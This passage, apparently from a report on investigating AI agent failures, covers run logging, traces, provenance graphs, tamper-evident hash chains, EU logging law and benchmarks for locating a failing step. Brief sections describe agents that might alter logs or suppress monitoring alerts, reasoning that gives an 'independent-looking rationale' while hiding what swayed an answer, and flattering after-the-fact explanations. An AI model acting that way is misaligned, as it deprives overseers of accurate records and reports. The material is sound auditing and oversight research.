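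Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved more than one participant, so even a complete record often names several, and people may still disagree about what happened. Human annotators checked samples of the reconstructed chains of events and confirmed between 62% and 86% of them, counting a chain only if every link and every credited participant was right. The study covers one scientist at one instrument, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere.

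### One step and one approval

Here is what a sufficient record of step 4 in the invoice case could look like, with invented details.

| Field | Step 4 |
|---|---|
| Run and time | Run 0512-A, 12 May, 09:14:31 |
| Model requested | example-model-3 |
| Model that answered | example-model-3, build of 28 April |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2; harness version 5.1 |
| Brief in force | Version 1, by the manager: "close the invoices from last quarter" |
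| Permissions in force | Read invoices and mark them; closing and sending letters need approval |
| Full input | System prompt, brief, steps 1 to 3 with the whole help page; nothing dropped |
| Written reasoning | "Last quarter means January to March." |
| Action | Select invoices dated 1 January to 31 March and mark them for closing |
| Raw result | 212 invoices marked |
| State before and after | 0 marked; 212 marked |
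| Harness errors | None |
| Sources | Invoice list: step 2. Date range: no source |

The approval needs a record of its own.

| Field | Approval |
|---|---|
| Shown to | The manager, 12 May, 09:31:02 |
| Text on screen | "Last quarter's invoices ready to close. Customer letters ready to send." |
| Other material on offer | None |
| Action released | Close 212 invoices dated 1 January to 31 March; send 87 letters |
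| Questions asked | None |
| Decision | Approved at 09:31:11, after 9 seconds |

The first record supports the manager's complaint about the agent, since the correct dates were in the agent's input and nothing had removed them. It doesn't show why the agent failed to use them. In the second record, the dates appear in the released action but not in the on-screen text. Nine seconds was long enough to read two short sentences, so the auditor's case against the manager is weaker than it first seemed, and whoever designed the summary shares the blame. The manager could still have asked which dates "last quarter" covered.

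### Traces and spans

Software engineers already have a standard format for recording much of this. A span is the record of one operation, with a name, a start and end time, labelled details called attributes, and a pointer to the operation that started it. A trace is the tree that these spans form. For the invoices, the top span would cover the whole run, with a span below it for each step. Each step would contain one span for the model call and others for any tool calls. The correspondence agent's work would form its own branch. An engineer could quickly see from the trace that step 3 opened the help page and step 4 did not.

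Traces from different products are easier to combine if the products use the same names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard names for generative AI, called "semantic conventions". According to a timeline by the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added definitions of tools and details of tool calls, 1.39 added coverage of the Model Context Protocol (a common way of connecting models to tools), 1.40 added a span for retrieving documents, and 1.41 added a span for a whole workflow.

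The conventions are still unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that as of 21 August they had "Development" status and no official release. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also tells developers whose tools follow version 1.36 or earlier not to change which version those tools emit by default. Two components of one agent may therefore record the same thing under different names, so the log should include the version each one uses.

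OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* distinguishes the model that the software requested from the model that responded. The provider's name in a span may differ from the real provider, because one company's software can connect to another company's model. Recording the text of prompts and answers is optional, and the recording software should leave it out by default. Unless someone turned on content recording before the incident, a team can have traces for every run and still lack the full input at step 4.

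### Provenance graphs

A trace shows which operation started which, but an investigator also wants to know which piece of data came from which. A provenance graph records this. The usual standard is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It has three basic categories: entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (people, organisations or software). Links between them record which entities an activity used or generated, and which agents were responsible for it.

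*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents. It represents each call to a language model as an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model and generates a response. It links each tool use to the model calls that informed it, and the resulting data to the agent that produced them. The same graph includes ordinary software steps, so a user can trace an error through both the agent's steps and the ordinary ones.

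They designed it for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer as the printer lays it down, a physics model predicts the effects of several control options, and an agent using GPT-4o picks one. Each choice feeds into the next, and a print can have thousands of layers. If the choice for layer 2 looks wrong, a query follows the links backward to the prompt, the response, the scores and the original sensor readings. A second query follows them forward to every later layer the choice affected. In the invoice case, the forward query would list the customers who need a correction.

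Souza and colleagues demonstrated these queries on a workflow that imitates the planned one, because the live link between sensors and simulation was still under development. They did not measure how often the graph leads people to the right cause. In PROV, "used" means only that an activity had the data as an input. The help page would therefore appear as an input to the model call at step 4 whether or not the agent read and applied the dates.

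Hu and colleagues want provenance that goes further and measures influence. They argue that ordinary logs are too coarse for this, because developers design them to catch failures in single components, while harm often comes from a combination that nobody planned. They define the causal contribution of a party p to a harm ω in a run τ as

κ = Pr(ω | τ) − Pr(ω | τ₋ₚ)

where τ₋ₚ is the same run with that party's relevant decisions neutralised. Suppose that the invoice run, as it happened, would end in wrong letters 90% of the time. If dates in the brief would cut this to 5%, the manager's wording contributes 0.85. If a correct choice at step 4 would cut it to 2%, the agent's choice contributes 0.88. These invented numbers add up to more than 1 because either change would have prevented most of the harm. To turn them into shares of responsibility, Hu and colleagues count only parties who could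 have foreseen the harm, divide responsibility among them in proportion to κ, and assign any remainder to institutions that had the power to close the gap and failed to.

Logs don't contain κ because its second probability belongs to a run that never took place, so estimating it means running the task again. Hu and colleagues offer early evidence that part of the signal is available before a run ends. They trained monitors to read unfinished runs on four sets of test tasks, and all the monitors predicted failure much better than chance. Predicting a failure doesn't identify its cause, however. In one example, an agent on a website typed "CMU" into a search box, a pattern their monitor associated with a 51% risk of failure. The researchers attribute this to the developer of the agent's search tool, who didn't specify the limits of retrieval. But a vague brief or a poor choice by the model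 could have produced the same search, and the recorded pattern doesn't show which of the three was responsible.

### Cost, privacy and tampering

Full capture sounds more expensive than it is, at least for text. If each step adds c tokens (the small units of text that models process) to the input and the harness resends everything each time, the inputs of an N-step run add up to

c × N(N + 1)/2

If each input to the model contains all the text so far, logging every input in full stores the same text many times. For a run of 100 steps that each add 2,000 tokens, the log would hold 10.1 million tokens, although the run contains only 200,000 tokens of unrepeated text. Storing each piece of text once, with a list of the pieces in each input, takes about a fiftieth of the space and loses nothing. Screenshots and full system snapshots take far more room, so a team may have to save them only just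 before actions it can't undo.

Hu and colleagues consider the objection that the cost of provenance favours rich companies and slows down useful products. They reply that lack of trust holds back adoption of agents more than anything else, and that provenance would build trust. Even if they're right, a small firm must pay for the records before it sees the benefit. Matching the amount of record-keeping to the risk seems a better answer. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping records longer for agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account, even before anything has gone wrong.

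Privacy is the harder problem, because a complete log of the invoice run contains customers' names and debts. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports can contain redacted logs, while the company keeps the complete ones for investigators to request. They recommend storing logs for an initial period that a company can extend if an investigation requires it, and they cite Anthropic's practice at the time of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements under which the companies store nothing by default, which may make a full investigation impossible. The firm in the invoice case discovered its error after a week, but an error in annual accounts could easily go unnoticed until after a 30-day log has been deleted.

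An employer that times every approval to the second can also use the data to rank its staff, and employees who expect that may leave screens open to look careful. Allowing access to the data only for investigations would protect both the staff and the quality of the evidence.

A log is also less reliable if anyone involved in the failure can change it, including the agent, which may have permission to edit files on the machine where the log is stored. The risk is plausible, since *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on misaligned agent activity whose title refers to suppressing monitoring alerts. The simplest protection is for the harness to send each record to a system that the agent and its users can't write to.

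A hash chain can expose later edits. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text, and each entry's fingerprint hᵢ covers both the record rᵢ and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Changing one old record alters every fingerprint after it. If an outside party holds a copy of the latest fingerprint, nobody can change earlier records without being noticed. The method can't detect a record that was false when the harness wrote it, or an event that the harness never recorded.

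### What European law requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires some logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These rules probably wouldn't apply to an agent that closes a firm's invoices.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the system is on the market, and let deployers, the organisations that use the system, monitor its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same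 duty on deployers.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July. According to the industry federation Leaseurope, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and all three articles are in those sections.

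A company could comply with these articles and still be unable to tell a human error from a model's. Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. They don't have to include what those people saw. The six-month minimum is still useful, because it is much longer than a 30-day default and gives deployers a reason to keep their own copies.

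### The model's written reasoning as evidence

An investigator opening the record of step 4 will probably read the agent's written reasoning first. Ezell and colleagues list it among the few records that can help identify every kind of cause, whether in the system's design, its surroundings or the agent's own errors. But they warn that the written reasoning may not faithfully reflect how the agent reached its decision, and later research supports this warning.

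Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which written reasoning, or "chain of thought", can mislead.

| What goes wrong | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer, and the text is a justification made to fit | Plant a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs to write the text in order to compute, but the words do not describe the computation | Remove or alter parts of the text and see whether performance drops as expected |
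| The exact wording carries hidden content | Paraphrase the text and see whether performance drops |

No single test catches all three. A model can depend heavily on its written steps and still omit the cue that decided the matter.

Results from the second kind of test vary widely between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from the reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. Most general-purpose models rarely changed their answers, which the paper calls a sign of "decorative" reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, was an exception. Removing a step changed its answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% of the time on medical questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers changed 54% of the time on school mathematics. Some tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive,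 can be done without any reasoning, so a step that doesn't affect the answer is not necessarily false. These models are also at least a generation old.

Laboratories report that the reasoning of newer models reveals somewhat less about what influenced their answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model reads a record of Astra's work and answers a question about it, such as whether a planted hint influenced the answer. Across most lengths of reasoning, the second model did worse with Astra's reasoning than with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. In a set of health questions involving a patient's opinion, the problem remained even when the reasoning was longer. The planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". Astra's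 final answers to those questions mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did, so the final message is worth logging as well as the reasoning.

Short reasoning no longer means that the decision was simple. The UK AI Security Institute, which also tested Astra, estimated that Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes without writing out any reasoning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was under 4 minutes. The institute notes that its estimate for Astra may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. An empty reasoning field at step 4 would therefore be little evidence of how the agent chose the dates.

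Customers often receive only a summary of the reasoning, and in the institute's tests of long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. Davies and Bearman propose that developers give qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and government bodies, access to the raw text. Developers have reasons to be careful, since competitors could train models on the text and it sometimes contains dangerous information. For now, a firm may be unable to log the real reasoning however much it spends.

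Written reasoning is still worth keeping. In the same tests by OpenAI, a second model that could read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Mentions in the reasoning are usually better evidence than omissions. If the invoice agent had written that the help page gave February to April but that the manager probably meant the calendar quarter, an investigator could be fairly confident that the agent had taken in the page. The agent actually wrote "Last quarter means January to March", so the investigator can't tell whether it overlooked the page or had an unstated reason to disregard it.

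### Explanations after the event

The reasoning the agent wrote when it chose those dates is stronger evidence than the fluent explanation it will give if asked later. The model has no recording of its earlier computation, so it answers from the text now in its input. That text may be missing material that was there at step 4, or include news of the complaint, which wasn't. If the developer has updated the model since then, a different model is answering.

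*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that models may give coherent but misleading explanations because of bias, fabrication or a tendency to please the person asking. A manager who asks "Why did you ignore the help page?" has already suggested part of the answer. The same question can also produce different explanations on different runs, so a single explanation proves little, including the public confessions that some agents have produced after an incident.

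Researchers can check some of a model's explanations for its answers by asking for a kind that makes a testable prediction. For instance, they can ask which words in a text decided the answer, then delete those words and repeat the question. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used such checks and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the task. It concluded that these explanations "cannot generally be trusted", and that free-form ones, which nobody can check this way, deserve no more trust.

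*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al., 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favor of models' explanations. In the study, other models predicted how a model would behave, with and without seeing its explanation of an earlier answer. Seeing the explanation improved prediction accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. But even for the best models, it corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations therefore contain information about how a model tends to decide. However, knowing a model's general tendencies does not establish what happened in a particular run.

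An agent's explanation is most useful as a suggestion about what to test. If the invoice agent replies that it assumed calendar quarters because the brief gave no dates, an investigator can add the dates and rerun step 4. The investigator can also give the same log to a different model and ask why the agent chose January to March. If the second model gives the same explanation, the agent's account adds no information beyond what is in the log.

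People's later accounts of their decisions can also be unreliable. A manager who approved a summary in nine seconds may sincerely remember checking it. Luthra and colleagues cite a study in which Kalinin and colleagues reconstructed microscope sessions from instrument records but could not fully recover why the operators made their decisions. A one-line reason typed at approval would be better evidence than an interview a week later, although people who approve dozens of actions a day will soon start typing the same line.

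## Finding the step where the failure began

A complete log lets an investigator check any step, but the investigator still has to work out which one to check. That takes a few minutes in the invoice run, but much longer in a run with dozens of steps and several agents. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) needed about 84 hours of expert time to label 184 failed runs, or 27 minutes each. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to do the search. The models' success rates are hard to compare, partly because the studies define the responsible step differently.

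### Four definitions of the responsible step

Zhang and colleagues released their labelled runs as a data set called Who&When, which many later studies use. Their definition of the decisive step compares the failed run with an imagined, corrected one. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. Step t is decisive if

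Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. The annotators have to judge how much of the later run to adjust, because if they also corrected every later mistake, even a harmless early one would count as decisive.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, taking each agent's job into account. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a checking agent two steps later is supposed to catch such errors but doesn't. The paper holds the checking agent responsible, because the team could still have recovered until then.

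Wang and colleagues look for the earliest fault that led to the failure, whether it was in an agent's decision, a tool, or a web page.

Rahman and colleagues look for the first mistake, judged without hindsight. They count only decisions that change something and lead the task away from a solution, but a mistake counts even if a later step makes up for it.

These definitions can give four different answers for one short run. In an invented example, a manager asks a team of agents to book a room for twelve people on Friday.

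1. The booking agent opens a room list, which is out of date and gives Room A fourteen seats. The room now has ten.
2. The agent reserves Room A for Thursday, although the request says Friday.
3. It rereads the request and moves the reservation to Friday.
4. It opens Room A's own page, which gives the correct figure of ten seats, and confirms the booking anyway.
5. A checking agent, whose job is to compare seats with guests, approves the booking without looking at either number.
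6. The team sends the invitations, and on Friday two people have nowhere to sit.

| Definition | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest fault that reaches the failure | 1 | The wrong number of seats entered the run here, although the agent had no reason to doubt it |
| First mistake without hindsight | 2 | The request said Friday, so the choice was wrong even though the agent soon repaired it |
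| Decisive step | 4 | Rejecting Room A here would have saved the booking, while correcting the date at step 2 would have changed nothing |
| Point where failure becomes inevitable | 5 | The checking agent missed the last planned chance to catch the error |

Real runs produce similar disagreements. Wang and colleagues compared their own answers with the Who&When labels for 88 runs and found that they had chosen the same step in 40, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Where their step was earlier, it was usually because the plan contained a wrong assumption before any agent acted on it. In most of the runs where it was later, the agents had repaired the labelled mistake and a different fault had caused the failure. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of this kind. The coordinating agent recovered from the labelled mistake by switching from a web-browsing agent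 to a file-reading one, and the run failed for good only later, when an agent invented a file path.

The best definition depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs the decisive step or the earliest fault. Someone deciding whether a person or a model made the error should start with the first mistake, because that judgement depends on what each knew at the time. The choice of definition can also move responsibility from an agent to a person. In the invoice case, three of the definitions lead to step 4, where the agent chose January to March. If the manager's job included checking the dates, the rule about inevitable failure would lead to the approval instead.

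### Asking a model to read the log

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a model to read a failed run.

- All at once: the model gets the task and the entire log, and names the responsible agent and step.
- Step by step: the model gets the log one step at a time, judges whether the newest step contains a mistake, and stops at the first one it finds.
- Halving: the model gets the entire log and says which half contains the mistake. It then gets only that half and repeats the choice until one step remains.

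Reading the whole log at once uses the fewest tokens. On the longer runs, it used an average of 17,106, compared with 34,659 for repeatedly halving the log and 87,720 for reading step by step. Halving used about twice as many tokens as reading everything at once, as expected, because a log of N tokens takes N + N/2 + N/4 + …, which approaches 2N.

Each method has a weakness. A model that reads step by step can stop too early. If it wrongly flags 5% of good steps and the real mistake is at step 20, it has only a 38% chance of reaching that step (0.95¹⁹). Halving a 64-step log takes six decisions, so a model that gets each one right 90% of the time finds the mistake in 53% of runs (0.9⁶). Each decision also discards half of the remaining log, which may contain the evidence that a later step was wrong. Reading the whole log at once avoids these problems, but models often struggle to find one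 detail in a long text.

In May 2025, with GPT-4o as the judge, reading the whole run at once was best at identifying the responsible agent (53.5%), and reading step by step was best at identifying the step (14.2%). Random guessing would have found the step in about 19% of the short runs and 4% of the long ones. Reading all at once did worse than random guessing on average, and all three methods almost never found the step in runs of more than 90 steps. The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. Although they were often wrong about individual runs, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-built system.

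Newer models have changed which reading method works best. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Halving found the exact step in 32% to 38% of runs, reading step by step in 22% to 27%, and reading all at once in 15% to 18%. But reading all at once came within one step of the label in about 46% of runs, so some of its misses may be counting errors rather than wrong diagnoses.

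Deng and colleagues did better by having a model map the connections between steps before looking for the one that caused the failure. Their system, DeFA, records which later steps used each result, lists suspicious steps, and traces each one back to its sources and forward to its effects. In one run, a browsing agent retrieved a ranking of films at step 12, an assistant compared it with another ranking at step 16, and the team gave its answer at step 19. The retrieved table listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the assistant replaced it with the eleventh film, so it counted five shared films instead of six. The links from step 12 to 16 to 19 show that the retrieved information was correct and the error began at step 16.

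DeFA found the labelled step in 49% to 53% of runs, depending on the model. It needs many more model calls than a single reading of the log. For long logs, it relies on summaries of the parts it isn't examining, so it could miss a connection if a summary leaves out a relevant detail.

### Checking each step against rules

A model judge can also work from a list of broken rules. Barke and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built AgentRx to produce such a list. According to Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, AgentRx first converts the log to a standard format. A language model then writes rules that a correct run should obey, based on the tool descriptions, any written policy and the run itself.

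Each rule has a guard, which determines when the rule applies, and an assertion, which a program or a language model tests. In one shopping run, the agent looked up a product and reported that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a rule that counted the options in the tool's response and compared the total with the agent's. For step 4 of the invoice run, a rule could require the selected dates to match the quarter on the help page.

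AgentRx records each violation with its step number and evidence. A model judge reads these records together with the run and identifies the first failure from which the agents never recovered. It also picks one of nine causes, such as inventing information, misreading a tool's output or lacking information the task required. The judge can reject a recorded violation or answer that the evidence is inconclusive.

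Barke and colleagues tested it with GPT-5 on 170 failed runs that people had labelled.

| Type of work | Median steps | Correct step, judge alone | Correct step, best AgentRx version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier data sets | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

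The rules helped most in customer service, which has a written policy to check against. The gain on web and file tasks was fewer than two of the 44 runs. The last column slightly overstates the results because it uses the best of several versions for each type of work. The cheaper version of AgentRx cost $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone, and most of the difference went to writing the rules.

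A real violation can be a symptom of an earlier error. In one run, the coordinating agent wrongly treated a PDF as downloaded and planned around it. Much later, at step 51, a content filter blocked the run. Most of AgentRx's evidence concerned the block, so the judge identified the filter as the cause.

AgentRx was also poor at recognising missing information, which matters for separating human errors from model errors. Missing information was the most common cause of failure in the customer-service runs and accounted for a third of them. Barke and colleagues report results by cause for two versions, and the judge didn't identify any of these cases correctly in either. Rules based on tools and policies may be poorly suited to detecting information that nobody supplied.

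### Frontier judges and a small trained verifier

Rahman and colleagues turned their labelled runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE and asked six large models to find the first mistake in each run. The software and computer-use runs average roughly 30 steps, and the agents' mistakes occurred naturally. The table gives the share of 306 software runs, 541 computer-use runs and 38 science runs in which each model found the first mistake.

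| Judge | Software, exact step | Software, within 3 steps | Computer use, exact step | Computer use, within 3 steps | Science, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
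| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% | 39.5% |

The science runs are much shorter, which probably explains most of the higher scores there. In the other two kinds of work, the best judges came within three steps of the mistake about half the time, so their answers can narrow the search even when they miss the exact step.

Some judges missed the step because they didn't detect the failure. Claude Opus 4.6 found an error in only 31.7% of the faulty software runs. Among the runs where it found one, it identified the right step in about 23%, not far below GPT-5.5's 27%. GPT-5.5 was biased toward finding errors. It flagged 82% of the faulty software runs, but about two in five of all the runs it flagged had no error. These false alarms are a problem for a team that uses a judge to screen thousands of runs, though an investigator who already knows that a run failed can ignore them.

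Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, to label every step as correct or incorrect. They had Gemini 3 Flash write an explanation for each human label and trained Scout to produce such explanations. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding Scout when its own analyses of runs matched the human labels.

The reward had to discourage an easy trick. Most steps are correct, so a verifier that approves everything is usually right. If R_c is the share of correct steps that Scout approves and R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it catches, their average is 0.5 for a verifier that approves everything. Rahman and colleagues used the product instead, together with a smaller reward for a correct verdict on the whole run. For a run with mistakes, this gives

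r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

A verifier that approves everything now earns nothing on such a run, because R_i is 0 and the verdict is wrong.

According to Rahman and colleagues, Scout locates the first mistake more accurately than the much larger judges, including in science runs, which its training didn't cover. It can also help choose between several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, picking the attempt that Scout rated highest raised success from 81.8% to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when using Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose. That is good evidence that Scout can identify a successful run, but doing so is easier than finding the bad step in a failed one.

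A trained verifier takes little compute to use, but training one requires many labelled runs; Scout was trained on 1,904. *StepFinder* (2026) reduces that compute further by using a language model only to convert each step's text into numbers, which a small trained network then scores.

A trained verifier can also learn to rely on a quirk of its training data instead of finding the error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined Who&When Pro, a data set built by inserting one error into each run and then letting the agent continue. In 310 of 311 runs of one text-game agent, the written reasoning ended at the inserted error, a side effect of how the runs were resumed. Choosing the last step with any reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, about 41 percentage points above GPT-4.1. When Xu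 and Gao added reasoning after the error without changing the error itself, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while judges without this training lost at most 9.

Accuracy also depends on whether the errors were inserted or occurred naturally. In a data set containing both, a classifier that saw only the words of the current step located 65.7% of the inserted errors but 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The two kinds of failure also came from different types of task, which may account for part of the difference. TRAVERSE has no inserted errors, so Scout can't have learned to recognize them by their wording, although it could have learned other shortcuts. Teams should test any trained verifier on natural failures from their own agents before relying on it.

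### Signals inside the model

When a language model reads a log, the text produces patterns of numbers inside the model, called activations. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, investigated whether activations contain information about the failing step that is missing from the model's answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that gives each step the score

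s = w · x + b

where x is the model's activations at the end of the step, adjusted to a common scale, and w and b are values learned from labelled runs. The step with the highest score is the probe's answer.

The probes identified the failing step much more often than the models did when asked. Across three prompting methods, Qwen 2.5 7B identified it correctly in at most 14.3% of the short Who&When runs and 7.1% of the long ones. A probe on the same model was right in 47.6% of the short runs and 28.6% of the long ones. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

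The researchers also tried to bring this information into the model's answer with a technique they call grafting. Attention heads are the parts of a model that select which earlier text to draw on. The researchers identified heads that tend to focus on the failing step and heads that strongly influence the answer, then fed the step favoured by the first group into the second. This raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy to 30.2% on short runs and 10.7% on long ones.

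It is probably too strong to say that the model knows where the failure began. A probe learns from labels, so it may pick up what a labelled step usually looks like without diagnosing anything. Xu and Gao's word classifier found nearly all of the inserted errors in two agent systems by classifying each step on its own. Grafting is better evidence that the model has usable information, because the model produces the answer itself, but the researchers still used labels to find the locating heads.

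These methods need access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models don't usually provide. The largest model in the study has only 7 billion parameters, so the gap may be smaller in stronger models. *ReCast* (2026) also scores steps from internal representations, but uses a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. For now, a firm with access to a leading model can do at least as well by asking it to find the step. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 52.4% of the short runs, more than any of the probes.

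### Progress since 2025

Accuracy on Who&When has improved considerably. The data set has 126 short runs from teams that an algorithm assembled and 58 mostly longer runs from Magentic-One, a hand-built system. The table includes *FALAT* (2026), which searches backward and forward along the dependencies between steps.

| Date | Method | Runs | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Best reading methods, GPT-4o | Both kinds, weighted equally | 53.5% | 14.2% |
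| June 2026 | *FALAT* | Short | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| June 2026 | *FALAT* | Hand-built | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| October 2026 | Plain prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra | Short | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| October 2026 | Plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 | Hand-built | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| October 2026 | DeFA, GLM-5.2 | All 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports similar figures, 72.3% for the agent and 50.0% for the step, using a method that filters irrelevant material out of the log before a model judges it.

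The table slightly overstates the improvement. The 2025 average gives the difficult hand-built runs half the weight, but they make up less than a third of the 184 runs used for DeFA. Weighting the 2025 results to match DeFA's mix of runs raises the average from 14.2% to about 16.5%. The plain-prompt results also come from small samples. The percentages fit a test set of 28 hand-built runs, which would mean that Opus 4.8 beat the newer Opus 5 by a single run.

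Deng and colleagues report a much higher figure, 80.3%, for DeFA on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro. Even the simple reading methods scored between 64% and 72% there, so the inserted errors are probably easier to find. For long runs with natural mistakes, the results from Who&When and TRAVERSE suggest that a good general-purpose judge finds the exact step about a third of the time.

### Labels that blame the wrong agent

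Some of the labels that researchers treat as correct may be wrong. The content-filter crashes that Wang and colleagues found, described earlier, halted the coordinating agent in 26 of the 58 hand-built Who&When runs (45%). In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness supplied the final answer. Who&When labels an agent other than the coordinator, usually the web-browsing agent, as responsible for 21 of those 25 failures.

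Such a label may still describe a real mistake. The run with the missing PDF came from the same data set, and Barke and colleagues attributed its failure to the false belief about the download, treating the filter as a late symptom. But in about a fifth of the 44 Who&When runs in their web-and-file group, they named a safety block or access restriction as the cause. Correcting an agent's earlier mistake would not have saved a run that the filter was going to stop anyway. The log doesn't show what would have happened without the filter, so an investigator would have to run the task again to find out.

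These crashes also distort the scores, because a judge that has learned to blame the browsing agent will match many of the labels, while one that correctly blames the harness will lose marks. Investigators should therefore search for crashes and automatic fallback answers before asking which agent reasoned badly. An ordinary text search can find them without a language model.

Missing inputs also make some labels doubtful. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the 184 cases, nobody could reliably identify the responsible step from these logs. They built their own data set of 220 failed runs with complete inputs and had an agent search each log for evidence. With the full record, the agent found the labelled step in 30% of runs. This fell to 19% without the inputs, and to 17% when the description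 of the system was also missing.

### When experts disagree, or no step is to blame

Even with a complete log, experts don't always choose the same step. Two annotators independently marked the first mistake in each of the runs studied by Rahman and colleagues, and their agreement was 0.73 on a scale called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If pₑ is 5%, a kappa of 0.73 means the annotators agreed about 74% of the time. Most researchers would call that good agreement for a difficult judgement. However, the annotation screen for the science runs also showed suggestions from language models, which may have made the annotators agree more often. Using a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, Chen and colleagues found agreement of 0.72 on the agent but only 0.64 on the step.

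Experts agree much less without a strict definition. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that helped cause the failure in 289 runs, without telling them what a correct run should look like. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, if the agents start by writing code, an analyst who expected them to search the web first may mark that step as a mistake, while another may consider it reasonable.

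In and colleagues also found that a model asked the same question several times gives different answers, which often match different experts' views. They conclude that models scored badly on earlier benchmarks mainly because those benchmarks accept only one answer. This is probably part of the reason, but a judge that can name several steps also has an easier task. On TRAVERSE, where the annotators followed a strict definition and mostly agreed, the best judges still found fewer than a third of the first mistakes in software and computer use.

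They combine the experts' answers by ranking each step by the share of experts who marked it, so a step that all three marked ranks above a step that only one marked. An investigator could do the same with several people or several different models to get a short list of steps to test.

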